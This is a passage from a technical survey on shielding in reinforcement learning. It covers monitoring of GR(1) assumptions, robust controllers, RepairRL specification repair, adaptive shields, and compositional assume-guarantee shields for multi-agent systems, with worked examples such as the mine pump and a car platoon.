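The safety shield was designed to stop the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad, but it did nothing to bring the lander to the pad. This comparison shows most directly what enforcing progress adds. The proofs don't apply here because the lander has momentum and often doesn't move as the grid predicts, so the 87% success rate is only a measured result, obtained with a well-chosen β.

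An inaccurate model causes more trouble for liveness than for safety, because the agent might try forever to use a route that exists only in the model. Anand and colleagues suggest combining a model that includes too much, for safety, with one that includes too little, for liveness, but leave this to future work.

### When progress depends on the environment

Many systems can make progress only if the environment lets them. Suppose that high water and methane can occur together in the mine, that the pump must stay off whenever there is methane, and that the water must not stay high for ever. If the methane never clears, the pump never runs, so no controller can meet this specification. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds the assumption

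GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane),

which means that the air is infinitely often free of methane for two steps in a row. The pump needs two steps because the specification assumes that the water is no longer high after two steps of pumping.

No finite observation can refute this assumption, since the air may always start to clear later. The paper's monitor can only warn when no two-step gap has occurred for a long time. If the assumption is false, the pump stays off and the mine stays flooded, without any step violating the specification.

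Probabilities can provide evidence when the formula can't. In the paper's simulator, methane has a 25% chance of clearing at each step. The chance that it lasts another 50 steps is 0.75⁵⁰, about one in 1.8 million, so an engineer who trusted the 25% figure would suspect a fault if it did. The engineer can instead assume that a gap in the methane occurs at least once in every 500 steps. A monitor can detect when this assumption fails, but it will also raise an alarm when the methane lasts unusually long and then clears.

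STARs can depend on a similar assumption. One version treats chance events as moves by an opponent and guarantees progress whatever happens. The other guarantees progress with probability 1, assuming that any outcome possible in the model will happen infinitely often if the agent keeps trying. A permanently jammed door violates this assumption, but no number of failed attempts proves that the door will never open.

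When both sides move at the same time, the agent may have to act randomly to make progress. Suppose a robot and a guard each choose one of two doors at every step, and the robot gets through only if they choose differently. A guard who can predict the robot's choices can block it forever, but if the robot chooses at random, it gets through half the time. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends templates to such games. Its live groups require the system to give a positive probability to every action that might, depending on the opponent's move, lead to progress.

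### Rewarding progress during training

A designer could instead reward the agent for making progress. The agent would then trade off the reward for crossing against every other reward, as it did with the penalties for unsafe actions in the first section. The designer would also have to retrain the agent if the goal changed, whereas a STAR would need only a new template.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a further limit on what training can guarantee. For an objective written in temporal logic, a learning algorithm can guarantee that its policy is probably close to the best possible after a known, finite number of interactions only if a fixed number of steps always decides whether the objective is met. "Cross within ten steps" meets this condition. "Cross infinitely often" and safety properties such as "never overflow"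 do not, because they concern the whole infinite run.

For example, suppose each crossing through the door between the two rooms has a one-in-a-million chance of locking it for good, while a slower route through a corridor carries no such risk. An agent that crosses 10,000 times during training has only a 1% chance of seeing the door lock. If it prefers the door to the corridor, it will almost certainly lock itself out at some point in an infinite run. More training would reveal this risk, but a rarer one could still go unnoticed.

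Yang and colleagues' result applies to environments the learner knows nothing about in advance. A STAR avoids the problem because its designer supplies a list of all possible transitions, including the one that locks the door. The STAR's guarantee holds regardless of how long the agent trained, provided the list is correct.

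## Detecting a failed assumption and responding to it

An arbiter shares a resource between two clients. Each client requests the resource through an input (r₁ or r₂), and the arbiter grants it through the corresponding output (g₁ or g₂). In *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012) specify the arbiter with one assumption and three guarantees.

| | Formula | Meaning |
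|---|---|---|
| Assumption | G ¬(r₁ ∧ r₂) | The clients never make requests in the same step. |
| Guarantee 1 | G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) | The arbiter never grants both requests at once. |
| Guarantee 2 | G(r₁ → X g₁) | Client 1 gets the resource one step after each request. |
| Guarantee 3 | G(r₂ → X g₂) | Client 2 gets the resource one step after each request. |

One correct controller for this specification serves both clients until they make requests in the same step. It then turns both grants off permanently, even if the clients never make simultaneous requests again. The specification permits this because it requires nothing of the controller once the assumption has failed. A robust controller for the same arbiter grants one of the two simultaneous requests, drops the other, and continues to serve both clients.

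| Step | Requests | Grants by the ordinary controller | Grants by the robust controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r₁ | None | None |
| 1 | r₁ and r₂ | g₁ | g₁ |
| 2 | None | None | g₁ |
| 3 | r₂ | None | None |
| 4 | None | None | g₂ |

No controller can answer both requests from step 1, so one missed grant is unavoidable. The ordinary controller's failure at step 4 was avoidable.

### Monitoring the assumptions

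A monitor can check initial conditions and step rules while the system runs. It evaluates the initial conditions once and the step rules at every step, and keeps one bit that records whether all of them have held so far. For the arbiter, it only has to check that r₁ and r₂ are not both true. Some rules also require it to remember earlier steps. For example, to check the mine pump's assumption that two steps of pumping lower the water, it has to remember the last two pump commands.

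A false assumption can go unnoticed for a long time, because the alarm comes only when a violation occurs. If the two clients act independently and each makes a request in 1% of steps, their requests clash once in 10,000 steps on average. An engineer who watches the arbiter for 1,000 steps therefore has about a 90% chance of seeing no clash.

The time left to react after the alarm depends on the specification. When the arbiter's clients clash, the grants are due one step later, so the controller has one step to react. In the water tank, an excessive inflow can break the assumption and cause an overflow in the same second. Georgescu and colleagues use a version of the mine pump without the one-step delay between sensor and pump. In their example trace of a failed assumption, the pump is already running in methane, so a monitor would report the violation too late to prevent the danger.

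### Tolerating a limited number of violations

When an assumption fails, the best response is to keep meeting every guarantee. In their paper on handling assumptions, Bloem and colleagues describe several ways to prepare for this at design time. One is to weaken the step-rule assumptions as far as synthesis allows, in smaller increments than a person would use, so that fewer events count as violations.

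Ehlers and Topcu adapted k-resilience to GR(1). A k-resilient controller meets its guarantees as long as at most k violations of step-rule assumptions occur between periods without violations, and each of those periods is long enough for the controller to recover.

In the water tank, a margin can provide such tolerance. The controller opens the valve when the level is at most 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow add at most 6 litres. If an occasional surge brings 3 litres in one second instead of 2, a controller can tolerate one surge by opening the valve only at levels up to 92 litres and keeping it open only at levels up to 96 instead of 97. The level then reaches at most 92 + 7 = 99 litres. Each surge must be followed by two normal seconds, because two surges within the same three seconds could raise the level to 100.

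The arbiter can't tolerate even one clash in this way, because no margin lets it grant two requests at once. If each client could wait two steps for its grant, the arbiter could alternate between them and would need no assumption.

If tolerating violations of one assumption leaves less tolerance for another, Ehlers and Topcu's method lets the designer choose from a list of the best combinations. A simpler method adds recovery transitions to a finished controller. These are extra moves for when an assumption has failed but the controller can still meet all its guarantees if the assumptions hold from then on. The controller uses these moves where they exist, but its normal behaviour does not prepare for violations the way the lower valve limit does in the tank.

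### Recovering after a violation

When some failure is unavoidable, the controller can at least recover. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues extended the synthesis tool RATSY to guarantee this. In an ordinary GR(1) game, neither side can make a move that breaks its step rules. The extended tool puts these moves back into the game and marks them. The variable okᵉ is false whenever the environment breaks a step rule, and okˢ is false whenever the system does. The controller must then satisfy an additional condition:

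GF ¬okˢ → GF ¬okᵉ

The system may therefore make infinitely many errors only if the environment does too.

The ordinary recurrence conditions fit the same pattern. One counter cycles through the assumptions and another through the guarantees, and if the first completes infinitely many rounds, the second must as well. The controller must therefore satisfy two implications of the form "if a happens infinitely often, so does b", which makes the problem a Streett game with two pairs. The results for arbiters with more clients show that solving this game takes more time and produces larger circuits.

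| Clients | Ordinary circuit (lines of code) | Robust circuit (lines of code) | Ordinary synthesis time | Robust synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 501 | 0.04 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 5 | 324 | 5,614 | 0.18 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 10 | 1,072 | 90,215 | 0.81 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 15 | 2,215 | 6.2 million | 3.3 seconds | 7.3 hours |

In simulations, the robust arbiters usually made at most one error before recovering from an environment error. The formal condition is much weaker, since an arbiter could ignore a million requests after a single clash and still satisfy it. If the clients clashed once a year forever, the arbiter could satisfy the condition without ever granting another request.

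Georgescu and colleagues explain that a definition called k-robustness assigns a weight to each violated formula and limits the total weight of the system's errors to k times that of the environment's. If every error has the same weight, the robust arbiter has a ratio of 1, because each clash leads to one missed grant. Counting errors works for step rules but not for recurrence conditions, whose violations do not happen at any particular step.

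### Degrees of violation

Tabuada and Neider's robust linear temporal logic replaces true and false with five truth values. "Always p" is fully true if p holds at every step. The other four values are increasing degrees of falsehood, depending on how often p fails. An implication is fully true only if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) describes this as allowing the guarantee to be violated only in proportion to violations of the assumption.

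For the arbiter, let p mean "the clients do not clash at this step", and let q mean "there is no double grant at this step, and every request made now is granted at the next step".

| How often p holds | How often q must hold, at least |
|---|---|
| At every step | At every step |
| At every step from some point on | At every step from some point on |
| Infinitely often | Infinitely often |
| At least once | At least once |
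| Never | No requirement |

The ordinary controller fails this test because, after a single clash, p holds at every later step but q fails at each new request. The robust controller passes because q holds at every step where p does. Unlike RATSY's condition, the logic still imposes a requirement when clashes keep happening, but it is a weak one. At steps without requests, q holds trivially, so even an arbiter that never grants anything can make q true infinitely often. The logic also doesn't distinguish one missed grant from a million, so both cases belong in the second row as long as the misses eventually stop.

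A controller that aims only for the best value it can force may miss a better one when the environment is not hostile. Nayak and colleagues compute adaptive strategies, which watch for moves that give the system an opportunity it could not have forced, and then aim for the best value still within reach. Strongly adaptive strategies also steer the game towards places where the environment is most likely to provide such opportunities, but they do not exist for every game. Both kinds take doubly exponential time to compute, no worse than ordinary synthesis from full temporal logic.

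### Calling a human in time

Some controllers hand difficult situations to a human operator. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) describes one by Li and colleagues that does so only when necessary, but early enough for the operator to respond.

This works only if trouble is predictable. The arbiter's clients may clash at any step without warning, so if the operator needed ten steps to respond, the controller would have to call at every step. Floods develop more slowly. In a simulated mine described below, the water rises by at most 2 units per step and counts as high at 10. A controller that calls for help whenever the water reaches 4, whether or not there is methane yet, gives the operator at least three steps before high water and methane can coincide.

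### Estimating which recurrence assumptions hold

Robust synthesis methods usually take recurrence assumptions for granted, because no finite observation can show that a condition has stopped recurring for good. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) presents a monitor that produces an estimate between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. The estimate approaches 1 if the condition keeps recurring and 0 if it stops. This requires the gaps between recurrences to have an upper limit, but the monitor does not need to know it.

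Their example is a vacuum cleaner that must visit every room infinitely often, assuming that every door opens infinitely often. An ordinary GR(1) controller may stop cleaning altogether if one door stays shut permanently. Krishna and colleagues instead compute a strategy in advance for every set of doors, so three doors require eight strategies. Each strategy visits as many rooms as possible if only the doors in its set keep opening, and never blocks the other doors. At every step, the robot picks a strategy at random, with probabilities that depend on the monitors' current estimates.

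Krishna and colleagues prove that the robot eventually settles on the right strategy with probability 1. In theory this may take exponentially long, but in their tests it took a few hundred steps. The proof assumes that the robot's movements do not affect which doors keep opening, so it would not apply to a household that shuts a door for good because the robot keeps coming through it. The number of strategies doubles with each added assumption, so ten assumptions require 1,024 strategies.

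### Repairing the specification during operation

All these methods prepare the response in advance. The RepairRL system in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* instead rewrites the specification of a learning agent's shield when an assumption fails. The repair has four steps:

1. A monitor checks every step against the assumptions. When it detects a violation, it pauses the agent.
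2. A learning program weakens the violated assumptions until they allow the observed trace.
3. The synthesis tool Spectra tests whether the original guarantees are still realizable. If they are, it computes a new shield.
4. If they are not, Spectra produces a counter-strategy, and the learning program weakens the guarantees so that this counter-strategy no longer leads to a violation. It repeats this until the specification is realizable.

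The learning program, ILASP, uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules consistent with given examples. The example in step 2 is the trace that broke the assumption, and the examples in step 4 come from the counter-strategies.

In the mine, the monitor raises the alarm when high water and methane occur together. The learner then removes the assumption that they never occur together. Spectra finds that the two guarantees now conflict, so the learner limits the rule about high water to steps without methane. This is one of the two changes considered in an earlier section, and the paper gives the danger of an explosion as the reason for choosing it.

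The paper proves that the repaired specification is realizable, that its assumptions allow the observed trace, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees are stronger than before. It does not prove that the weakened guarantees are still good enough. In the worst case, the repair removes every guarantee, although the learner tries smaller changes first.

The changes are also permanent, because repairs only weaken the specification. Maoz and Ringert's forklift once falsely detected a station, which violated an assumption for one step. RepairRL would treat such a reading as a fact about the environment, and any guarantee it weakened as a result would stay weakened after the sensor recovered. If a k-resilient controller exists, it suits brief faults better.

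### The mine pump experiment

In the simulated mine, water inflow varies, methane comes and goes, and electricity costs either 1 or 4 per unit. The agent is penalized for pumping, for switching the pump and for high water. The original guarantees allow it to save money by pumping early, while electricity is cheap.

The agents were trained with deep Q-learning for 200,000 steps in a mine where high water and methane never coincided, then tested in one where the two could coincide. An episode counted as successful if it satisfied the repaired guarantees throughout. The table gives test results averaged over ten training runs for the learning agents.

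| Controller or agent | Successful episodes | Reward | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller from the original specification | 0% | −821 | – |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 | – |
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | −672 | – |
| With a static shield for only one of the guarantees (two versions) | 0% | −669 and −814 | 1% and 40% |
| With a static shield that allows any action when the guarantees conflict | 0% | −747 | 40% |
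| With RepairRL | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 1% | −780 | – |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 1% | −691 | – |

The last two rows are standard methods that limit violations through training instead of by blocking actions. Both satisfied the guarantees in every training episode but almost never in the changed mine.

RepairRL earned a much better reward than the equally safe fixed controller. After training, the agent still needed the shield, which replaced about one in five of its actions.

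The contrast between 0% and 100% is partly due to the scoring, because one bad step makes a whole episode unsuccessful. The agent whose static shield allowed any action in a conflict spent about 99% of its steps in states where it could still meet both guarantees. In the remaining states it tended to run the pump despite the methane, and one such step is enough to cause an explosion.

The choice of target also matters because no agent could have met the original guarantees in the changed mine. A score of 100% means that the agent never pumped when methane was present and always pumped when the water was high and the air was clear, but the mine may not have stayed dry.

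The mine experiment also did not test a learning agent with a static shield built from the repaired specification. Such a shield would probably have done as well. High water and methane never coincided during training, so the original and repaired rules allowed the same actions, and the agent would have learned the same policy. A designer who had considered the conflict could have written the repaired rule at the start, without a monitor or a learner, so RepairRL is useful when the designer has overlooked something.

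### The Seaquest experiment

The experiment with the Atari game Seaquest does include this comparison. The submarine's oxygen tank holds 64 units, and the original specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit per step under water. In the test, it began using two units per step when the oxygen fell to 48. The researchers trained each agent for 10 million steps under the original conditions and repeated the experiment five times. A run counted as successful if the oxygen never ran out, whether or not the submarine rescued any divers.

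| Agent | Reward in training | Reward in the test | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 142 | 0 | 0% |
| With a simple shield that checks only the oxygen level | 377 | 0.2 | 1% |
| With a static shield from the original specification | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| With a static shield from the repaired specification | 262 | 76 | 100% |
| With RepairRL | 225 | 59 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 20 | 20 | 100% |
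| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 20 | 22 | 100% |

RepairRL kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but its reward fell by about three quarters. The paper attributes the lower rewards to the harder conditions and to the limits of what the agent learned under the original ones. Using the shield built in advance from the repaired specification gave a somewhat higher reward, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Constrained training was just as safe here, but only because it produced very cautious agents that earned little reward even under the original conditions.

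The repair deleted one assumption and two guarantees that the submarine would keep rescuing divers at the two deepest levels. At the faster oxygen rate, a full tank lasts 32 steps, which is too short for a return trip to either level. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a return trip takes 22 steps to a diver at depth 44, but 34 to one at depth 68 and 46 to one at depth 92. The two guarantees would remain deleted even if the oxygen rate later returned to normal.

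The designers had partly anticipated the change. Their specification already contained an input for the faster rate, a rule describing its effect, and assumptions that the input never came on. The learner only had to delete one of these assumptions, which is easier than inferring from the oxygen readings that the rate had doubled. The monitor could also detect the input before the faster rate used any extra oxygen.

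The timing of the fault was also favourable. From the greatest depth, 92, the submarine needs 23 steps to surface. At the faster rate, surfacing uses 46 units of oxygen, just within the 48 it has when the fault begins. If the fault had begun at 40 units, the oxygen would have lasted only 20 steps, and no repair could have saved a submarine at that depth. The original shield allows the submarine to be that deep with 40 units, because surfacing uses only 23 at the normal rate. The paper states as a corollary that the state in which a repair happens always lies in the new winning region. This does not follow from its theorem, because a specification can be realizable from the initial state even when the system is already in a state from which it must lose.

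Pausing for a repair is harmless in a simulator, because the simulation can be paused too, but in a real mine the water would keep rising. At the fastest inflow in the simulation, it would rise from the high-water mark to the maximum in four steps. A real installation would need a safe action in the meantime, such as switching the pump off, and some systems have no such action. The paper acknowledges that repairs could become a bottleneck for large specifications or frequent violations.

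### Choosing among repairs

RepairRL uses a repair procedure that Buckworth and colleagues published in 2023. Georgescu and colleagues found that this procedure can give up more than necessary, because it stops at the first repair that works. In their example, the arbiter for a lockable communication channel from an earlier section, the procedure responded to a lock by dropping both the assumption that the channel is never locked and the guarantee that the arbiter grants nothing during a lock. Replacing the assumption with a weaker one, that the channel always becomes unlocked again, would have preserved every guarantee.

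One method compares many possible repairs to a specification. It can add conditions to a rule, add exceptions, or change "always" into "infinitely often". It prefers repairs with stronger guarantees and, when the guarantees are the same, those with the strongest assumptions that still allow the observed trace. In all five case studies, it found a repair that kept every original guarantee.

Keeping every guarantee after an assumption fails can be unsafe. No controller can meet both of the mine pump's guarantees when high water and methane coincide. So a repair that keeps both guarantees must still assume that the two conditions will not coincide in the situations the controller will face, even though they just have. Georgescu and colleagues argue that weakening an assumption too much sacrifices guarantees unnecessarily. This makes sense for the communication channel, where the narrower assumption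 is likely to hold. In a mine, a second violation of the assumption could cause an explosion, so a rule that keeps the pump off whenever methane is present would be safer.

The search is also slow. For the mine pump, it went through 809 unrealizable and 3,762 realizable specifications before choosing one. Georgescu and colleagues say the method can't yet be used during operation, and suggest computing repairs in advance for failures that engineers can foresee. *INPROVF* (2025) instead uses language models to repair robot controllers after their assumptions fail.

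### Updating numbers in a fixed model

Some adaptive shields keep the structure of their model and change only the numbers in it. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) built a shield that updates a simplified Markov decision process from observations during operation. Its requirements are quantitative, such as a limit on a long-run average cost. They demonstrated it on urban traffic control, where conditions change over time. According to the RepairRL paper, the method updates the transition probabilities in a fixed graph, so, like other learned models, it cannot account for events that the graph leaves out.

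*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the bounds on unknown physical quantities. An expert writes a model with these bounds as parameters and proves, before operation, that the shield is safe for any correct bounds. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can describe both a controller's decisions and the continuous motion of a physical system.

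One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. A train moving at speed v with braking rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The shield lets it accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating for one control cycle. The actual acceleration differs from the commanded value u by an unknown factor θ and an unknown offset φ:

actual acceleration = θu + φ

If B is the strongest braking command, the train's worst-case braking rate is θB − φ, calculated with the lowest possible θ and the highest possible φ. Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the train travels at 20 m/s. With the initial bounds θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.1, the shield uses a braking rate of 0.5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 400 metres. If measurements improve the bounds to θ ≥ 0.9 and φ ≤ 0.05, the rate rises to 0.85 m/s² and the distance falls to about 235 metres, so the train can keep its speed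 for longer before braking.

Measurements contain noise, so any new bound may be wrong. The designer sets a total acceptable probability of failure, called the safety budget, and each new bound uses up part of it. With a budget of 0.001, for example, the shield could compute ten bounds that each have a 0.0001 chance of being wrong. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps its current bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is no greater than the budget.

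The agent can learn when to use the budget and how many measurements to combine, but it cannot see the measurements' values when it decides. Otherwise it could take several measurements and keep only the one that allowed it to go fastest, which would make the calculated error probabilities wrong.

Feng and colleagues compared agents with an adaptive shield, a non-adaptive shield and no shield. Neither shielded agent ever crashed. The table gives average returns after training and how often the unshielded agent crashed during training.

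| Task | No shield | Non-adaptive shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a single hilly route | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks with accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks with noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge in the dark | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

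In the last task, the other aircraft may or may not follow the standard rules for avoiding collisions. The shield treats it as hostile and permits a gentler manoeuvre only after observations show that it follows the rules. RepairRL instead starts with a convenient assumption and gives it up after a violation, so the agent is unprotected the first time the assumption fails. The approach of Feng and colleagues avoids this, but it requires the agent to begin cautiously and the designer to know bounds that are safe from the start.

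The adaptive shield added at most 15% to training time. The main burden is the expert work needed for proofs. The four case studies (the second and third rows of the table belong to the same one) produced 32 statements to prove. A prover handled 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and the other five each take an experienced user up to an hour.

The guarantee holds only if the real environment fits the model. In the train example, θ and φ are unknown but constant. If the brakes wore down after the train had measured them, the true braking rate could fall below the bound. The shield would not correct this, because it can only tighten a bound.

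## Dividing the specification among several learning agents

Some safety rules concern several agents at once. For example, cars in a platoon must not collide, and warehouse robots must not block each other. A designer could treat all the agents as one and build a central shield for them, but this shield would have to observe every agent and send each one its permitted actions at every step. It would also be too large to compute for more than a few agents.

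In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) encountered this limit with a platoon of cars. Once a second, each car gains 2 m/s, loses 2 m/s or keeps its speed. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, and the gap to the car in front must stay between 0 and 200 metres. Each car therefore has 16 possible speeds and, if we count in whole metres, about 200 possible gaps.

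| Cars | What a central shield must track | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 speeds and 1 gap | 51,200 |
| 3 | 3 speeds and 2 gaps | 164 million |
| 10 | 10 speeds and 9 gaps | About 6 × 10³² |

Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when the program had done less than 3% of the work. When they cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, computing the central shield took 78 minutes, while computing separate shields for the same problem took 3 seconds.

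### Why separate shields fail

Separate shields are small, but they can't coordinate while the system runs. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that simultaneously choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1,0). Each shield gives its agent a list of permitted actions, and any combination of actions from the two lists may occur.

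| Rule for making the lists | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Possible joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit an action if it is safe with some action of the other agent | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | All four, including (1,1) |
| Permit an action if it is safe with every action of the other agent | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Agent 2 promises always to play 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | (0,0) and (1,0) |

A shield that permits every action that might be safe is unsound, but one that permits only actions that are always safe rules out the best joint action. Promises make that joint action available again. A promise is a guarantee about one agent that other agents' shields may use as an assumption.

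A central shield would permit (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). No pair of lists permits exactly these three, because two lists that both contain 1 also permit (1,1). Separate shields must therefore block either (1,0) or (0,1), and someone has to choose which.

In larger systems, the strict rule can leave an agent with no safe action. When two cars in the platoon collide, they stop and no longer respond to their controllers. A car can't prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after such a crash it can't keep a safe distance from the car in front. If the car behind may do anything, a shield therefore exists only for the last car.

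Melcer, Amato and Tripakis proposed a method for building longer lists in 2022. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the method starts from one joint action that is known to be safe and adds actions to each agent's list as long as every combination stays safe. In the two-agent example, starting from (0,0), the method would allow (1,0) only if it extended agent 1's list before agent 2's. It doesn't consider which joint action yields more reward. Other researchers merge the shields of nearby agents while the system runs, which requires communication.

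### The composition rule and circular reliance

Computer scientists write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "if assumption A holds, component C guarantees G". Brorholt and colleagues start from a standard rule for a chain of components:

⟨⊤⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩, …, ⟨Gₙ₋₁⟩ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩

therefore ⟨⊤⟩ C₁ ‖ C₂ ‖ … ‖ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩

The symbol ⊤ means "true", so C₁ assumes nothing. The symbol ‖ means that the components run together. Each later component relies only on the guarantee of the one before it, and the last guarantee is the property φ that the whole system needs. In *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, Filippidis and Murray mention a refrigerator that can preserve food only if its socket supplies power. If the socket guarantees power without any assumption, and the refrigerator guarantees cold food when it has power, the two together guarantee cold food.

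Many systems don't form a chain, because neighbours depend on each other. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, consider traffic lights at neighbouring intersections. Each controller can prevent congestion at its own intersection only if its neighbours do the same. For two intersections, this gives

⟨G clear₂⟩ C₁ ⟨G clear₁⟩

⟨G clear₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G clear₂⟩

where clearᵢ means that intersection i is not congested. If both intersections are congested from the start, both lines are true, because both assumptions are false. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the intersections stay clear.

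Induction over time steps repairs the argument. It replaces the two lines with stronger conditions:

- Both intersections are clear at step 0.
- If both have been clear up to step t, then C₁ keeps intersection 1 clear at step t + 1, and C₂ does the same for intersection 2.

Suppose one of the two intersections became congested, and consider the first step at which either did. Both were clear at every earlier step, so by the second condition both are still clear at this step, which is a contradiction. Misra and Chandy's 1981 method uses the same delay, in that a process can break its guarantee only after its assumption has failed.

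The delay is essential. In the two-agent example, suppose each agent plays 1 on the assumption that the other plays 0 in the same step. Both assumptions are false, so neither agent has violated its assumption-guarantee pair, but the joint action is (1,1).

The argument also depends on there being a first step at which something goes wrong. Every violation of a safety property has such a step, but violations of liveness properties don't, so liveness properties need a different solution, described below.

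### Ordered reliance in a car platoon

Brorholt and colleagues avoid circularity by numbering the agents. Agent i may rely only on the promises of agents with lower numbers. The designer first writes a safety promise φᵢ for each agent so that all the promises together imply the global rule. The program then computes each agent's shield as follows:

1. It removes from the model all behaviour in which agents 1 to i − 1 break their promises.
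2. It reduces the model to the variables that agent i can observe. An observation counts as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe.
3. It computes an ordinary shield for φᵢ in this smaller model.

The cars in the platoon are numbered from back to front. The last car assumes nothing about the others, and every other car assumes, as human drivers do, that the car behind won't run into it. Computing one shield for the full 200-metre range took 6.5 seconds. All nine followers in a ten-car platoon can use copies of this shield because they have the same task. The front car has no shield and counts as part of the environment.

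The agents also learn in sequence. Once the shields have ruled out crashes from behind, a follower's situation depends only on the cars ahead. Training can therefore start at the front, with each car learning to follow cars whose policies are already fixed, so it faces the same distribution of situations in training as in use. When agents learn simultaneously, each agent's environment changes whenever another agent's policy does. The method requires that the dependencies between agents contain no cycle. The promises help to prevent cycles, because without them each car would also depend on the car behind.

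The cost of a run is the sum of all nine gaps over 100 seconds, so a lower cost means closer driving. Training in sequence reached a cost of 26,435, or an average gap of about 29 metres, compared with 71,871 for random behaviour. A single shielded policy for all nine cars was barely better than random, probably because it had to choose among 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions. The researchers also trained agents without shields using MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, with a penalty of 1,600 for every unsafe step. Most of these runs ended with much higher costs, but the best reached 16,854, an average gap of about 19 metres. Its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash.

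A second test used ten chemical production units that pass material to each other and to two consumers. No unit's tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers may not run empty. One of these two can't meet its demand from its outside supplier alone, so its shield needs a guarantee that the units feeding it won't run empty either. The designers therefore extended the rule against running empty to all ten units. Computing the shields took less than a second. Training in sequence gave a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a shielded central policy and 291 for the best MAPPO run.

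Each agent minimizes its own cost, so the total may be higher than necessary. The designer also has to find the promises by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call this an art, though both of their examples had natural candidates.

### Certifying a whole set of promises

Adalat and colleagues remove the restriction to an ordering. Their contract is a tuple of safety promises, one for each agent, and every agent may rely on all the others. A program certifies the contract if it meets two conditions. The promises together must imply the global safety rule, and the initial state must lie in the set

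ν W. {x : no promise is broken in x, and there are non-empty lists R¹, …, Rⁿ such that every joint action in R¹ × … × Rⁿ leads only to states in W}.

Here x records the state of the environment and, for each promise, the state of an automaton that tracks it. The program computes this set as it does for a single agent's shield, except that every combination of the agents' listed actions must be safe, whereas a single agent needs only one safe action. Each agent then receives its own list Rⁱ, which it must be able to work out from the contract and its own observations because the agents don't communicate during an episode.

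The promises may depend on each other because the program checks them all at once. The proof is by induction over time steps, as it is for a single agent's shield.

One of the test environments, Pressure Plate, shows how such a contract works. Two agents, the holders, keep two doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back through any door it has entered until it reaches the goal. Without promises from the holders, the runner has to allow for one of them stepping off its plate, so it can never enter a doorway. In the certified contract, each holder promises not to leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, and the runner promises to follow the safety rule.

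#### Choosing a contract during learning

Several contracts may be safe but lead to different rewards. In the two-agent example, "agent 2 always plays 0" allows (1,0), while "agent 1 always plays 0" allows (0,1). Adalat and colleagues therefore compute a library of certified contracts before training and choose among them while the agents learn. The program uses one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes and records the team's average reward. It then picks the contract with the best recent average, usually after adding a bonus for contracts it has rarely tried. Older results count for less because the agents' policies keep changing.

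The program switches contracts only between episodes. If the agents switched at different times, agent 1 could still be relying on "agent 2 always plays 0" when agent 2 had begun to rely on "agent 1 always plays 0", and both could play 1. Even a simultaneous switch can be unsafe. If the runner is behind a door when a new contract lets the holder leave its plate, the runner may be unable to get back. Starting each contract from a certified initial state avoids both problems.

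This makes every episode safe, but it doesn't guarantee the best reward. The best safe policy remains available only if some contract in the library permits it, and the paper does not prove that the selection settles on such a contract.

#### Experiments

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants in six environments, with three runs of a million steps for each. In three of the environments, no independent shields exist for the chosen safety rule.

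| Environment | Safety rule | Independent shields exist | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep a safe gap | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland (trains) | No deadlocks | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempts to collect food | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
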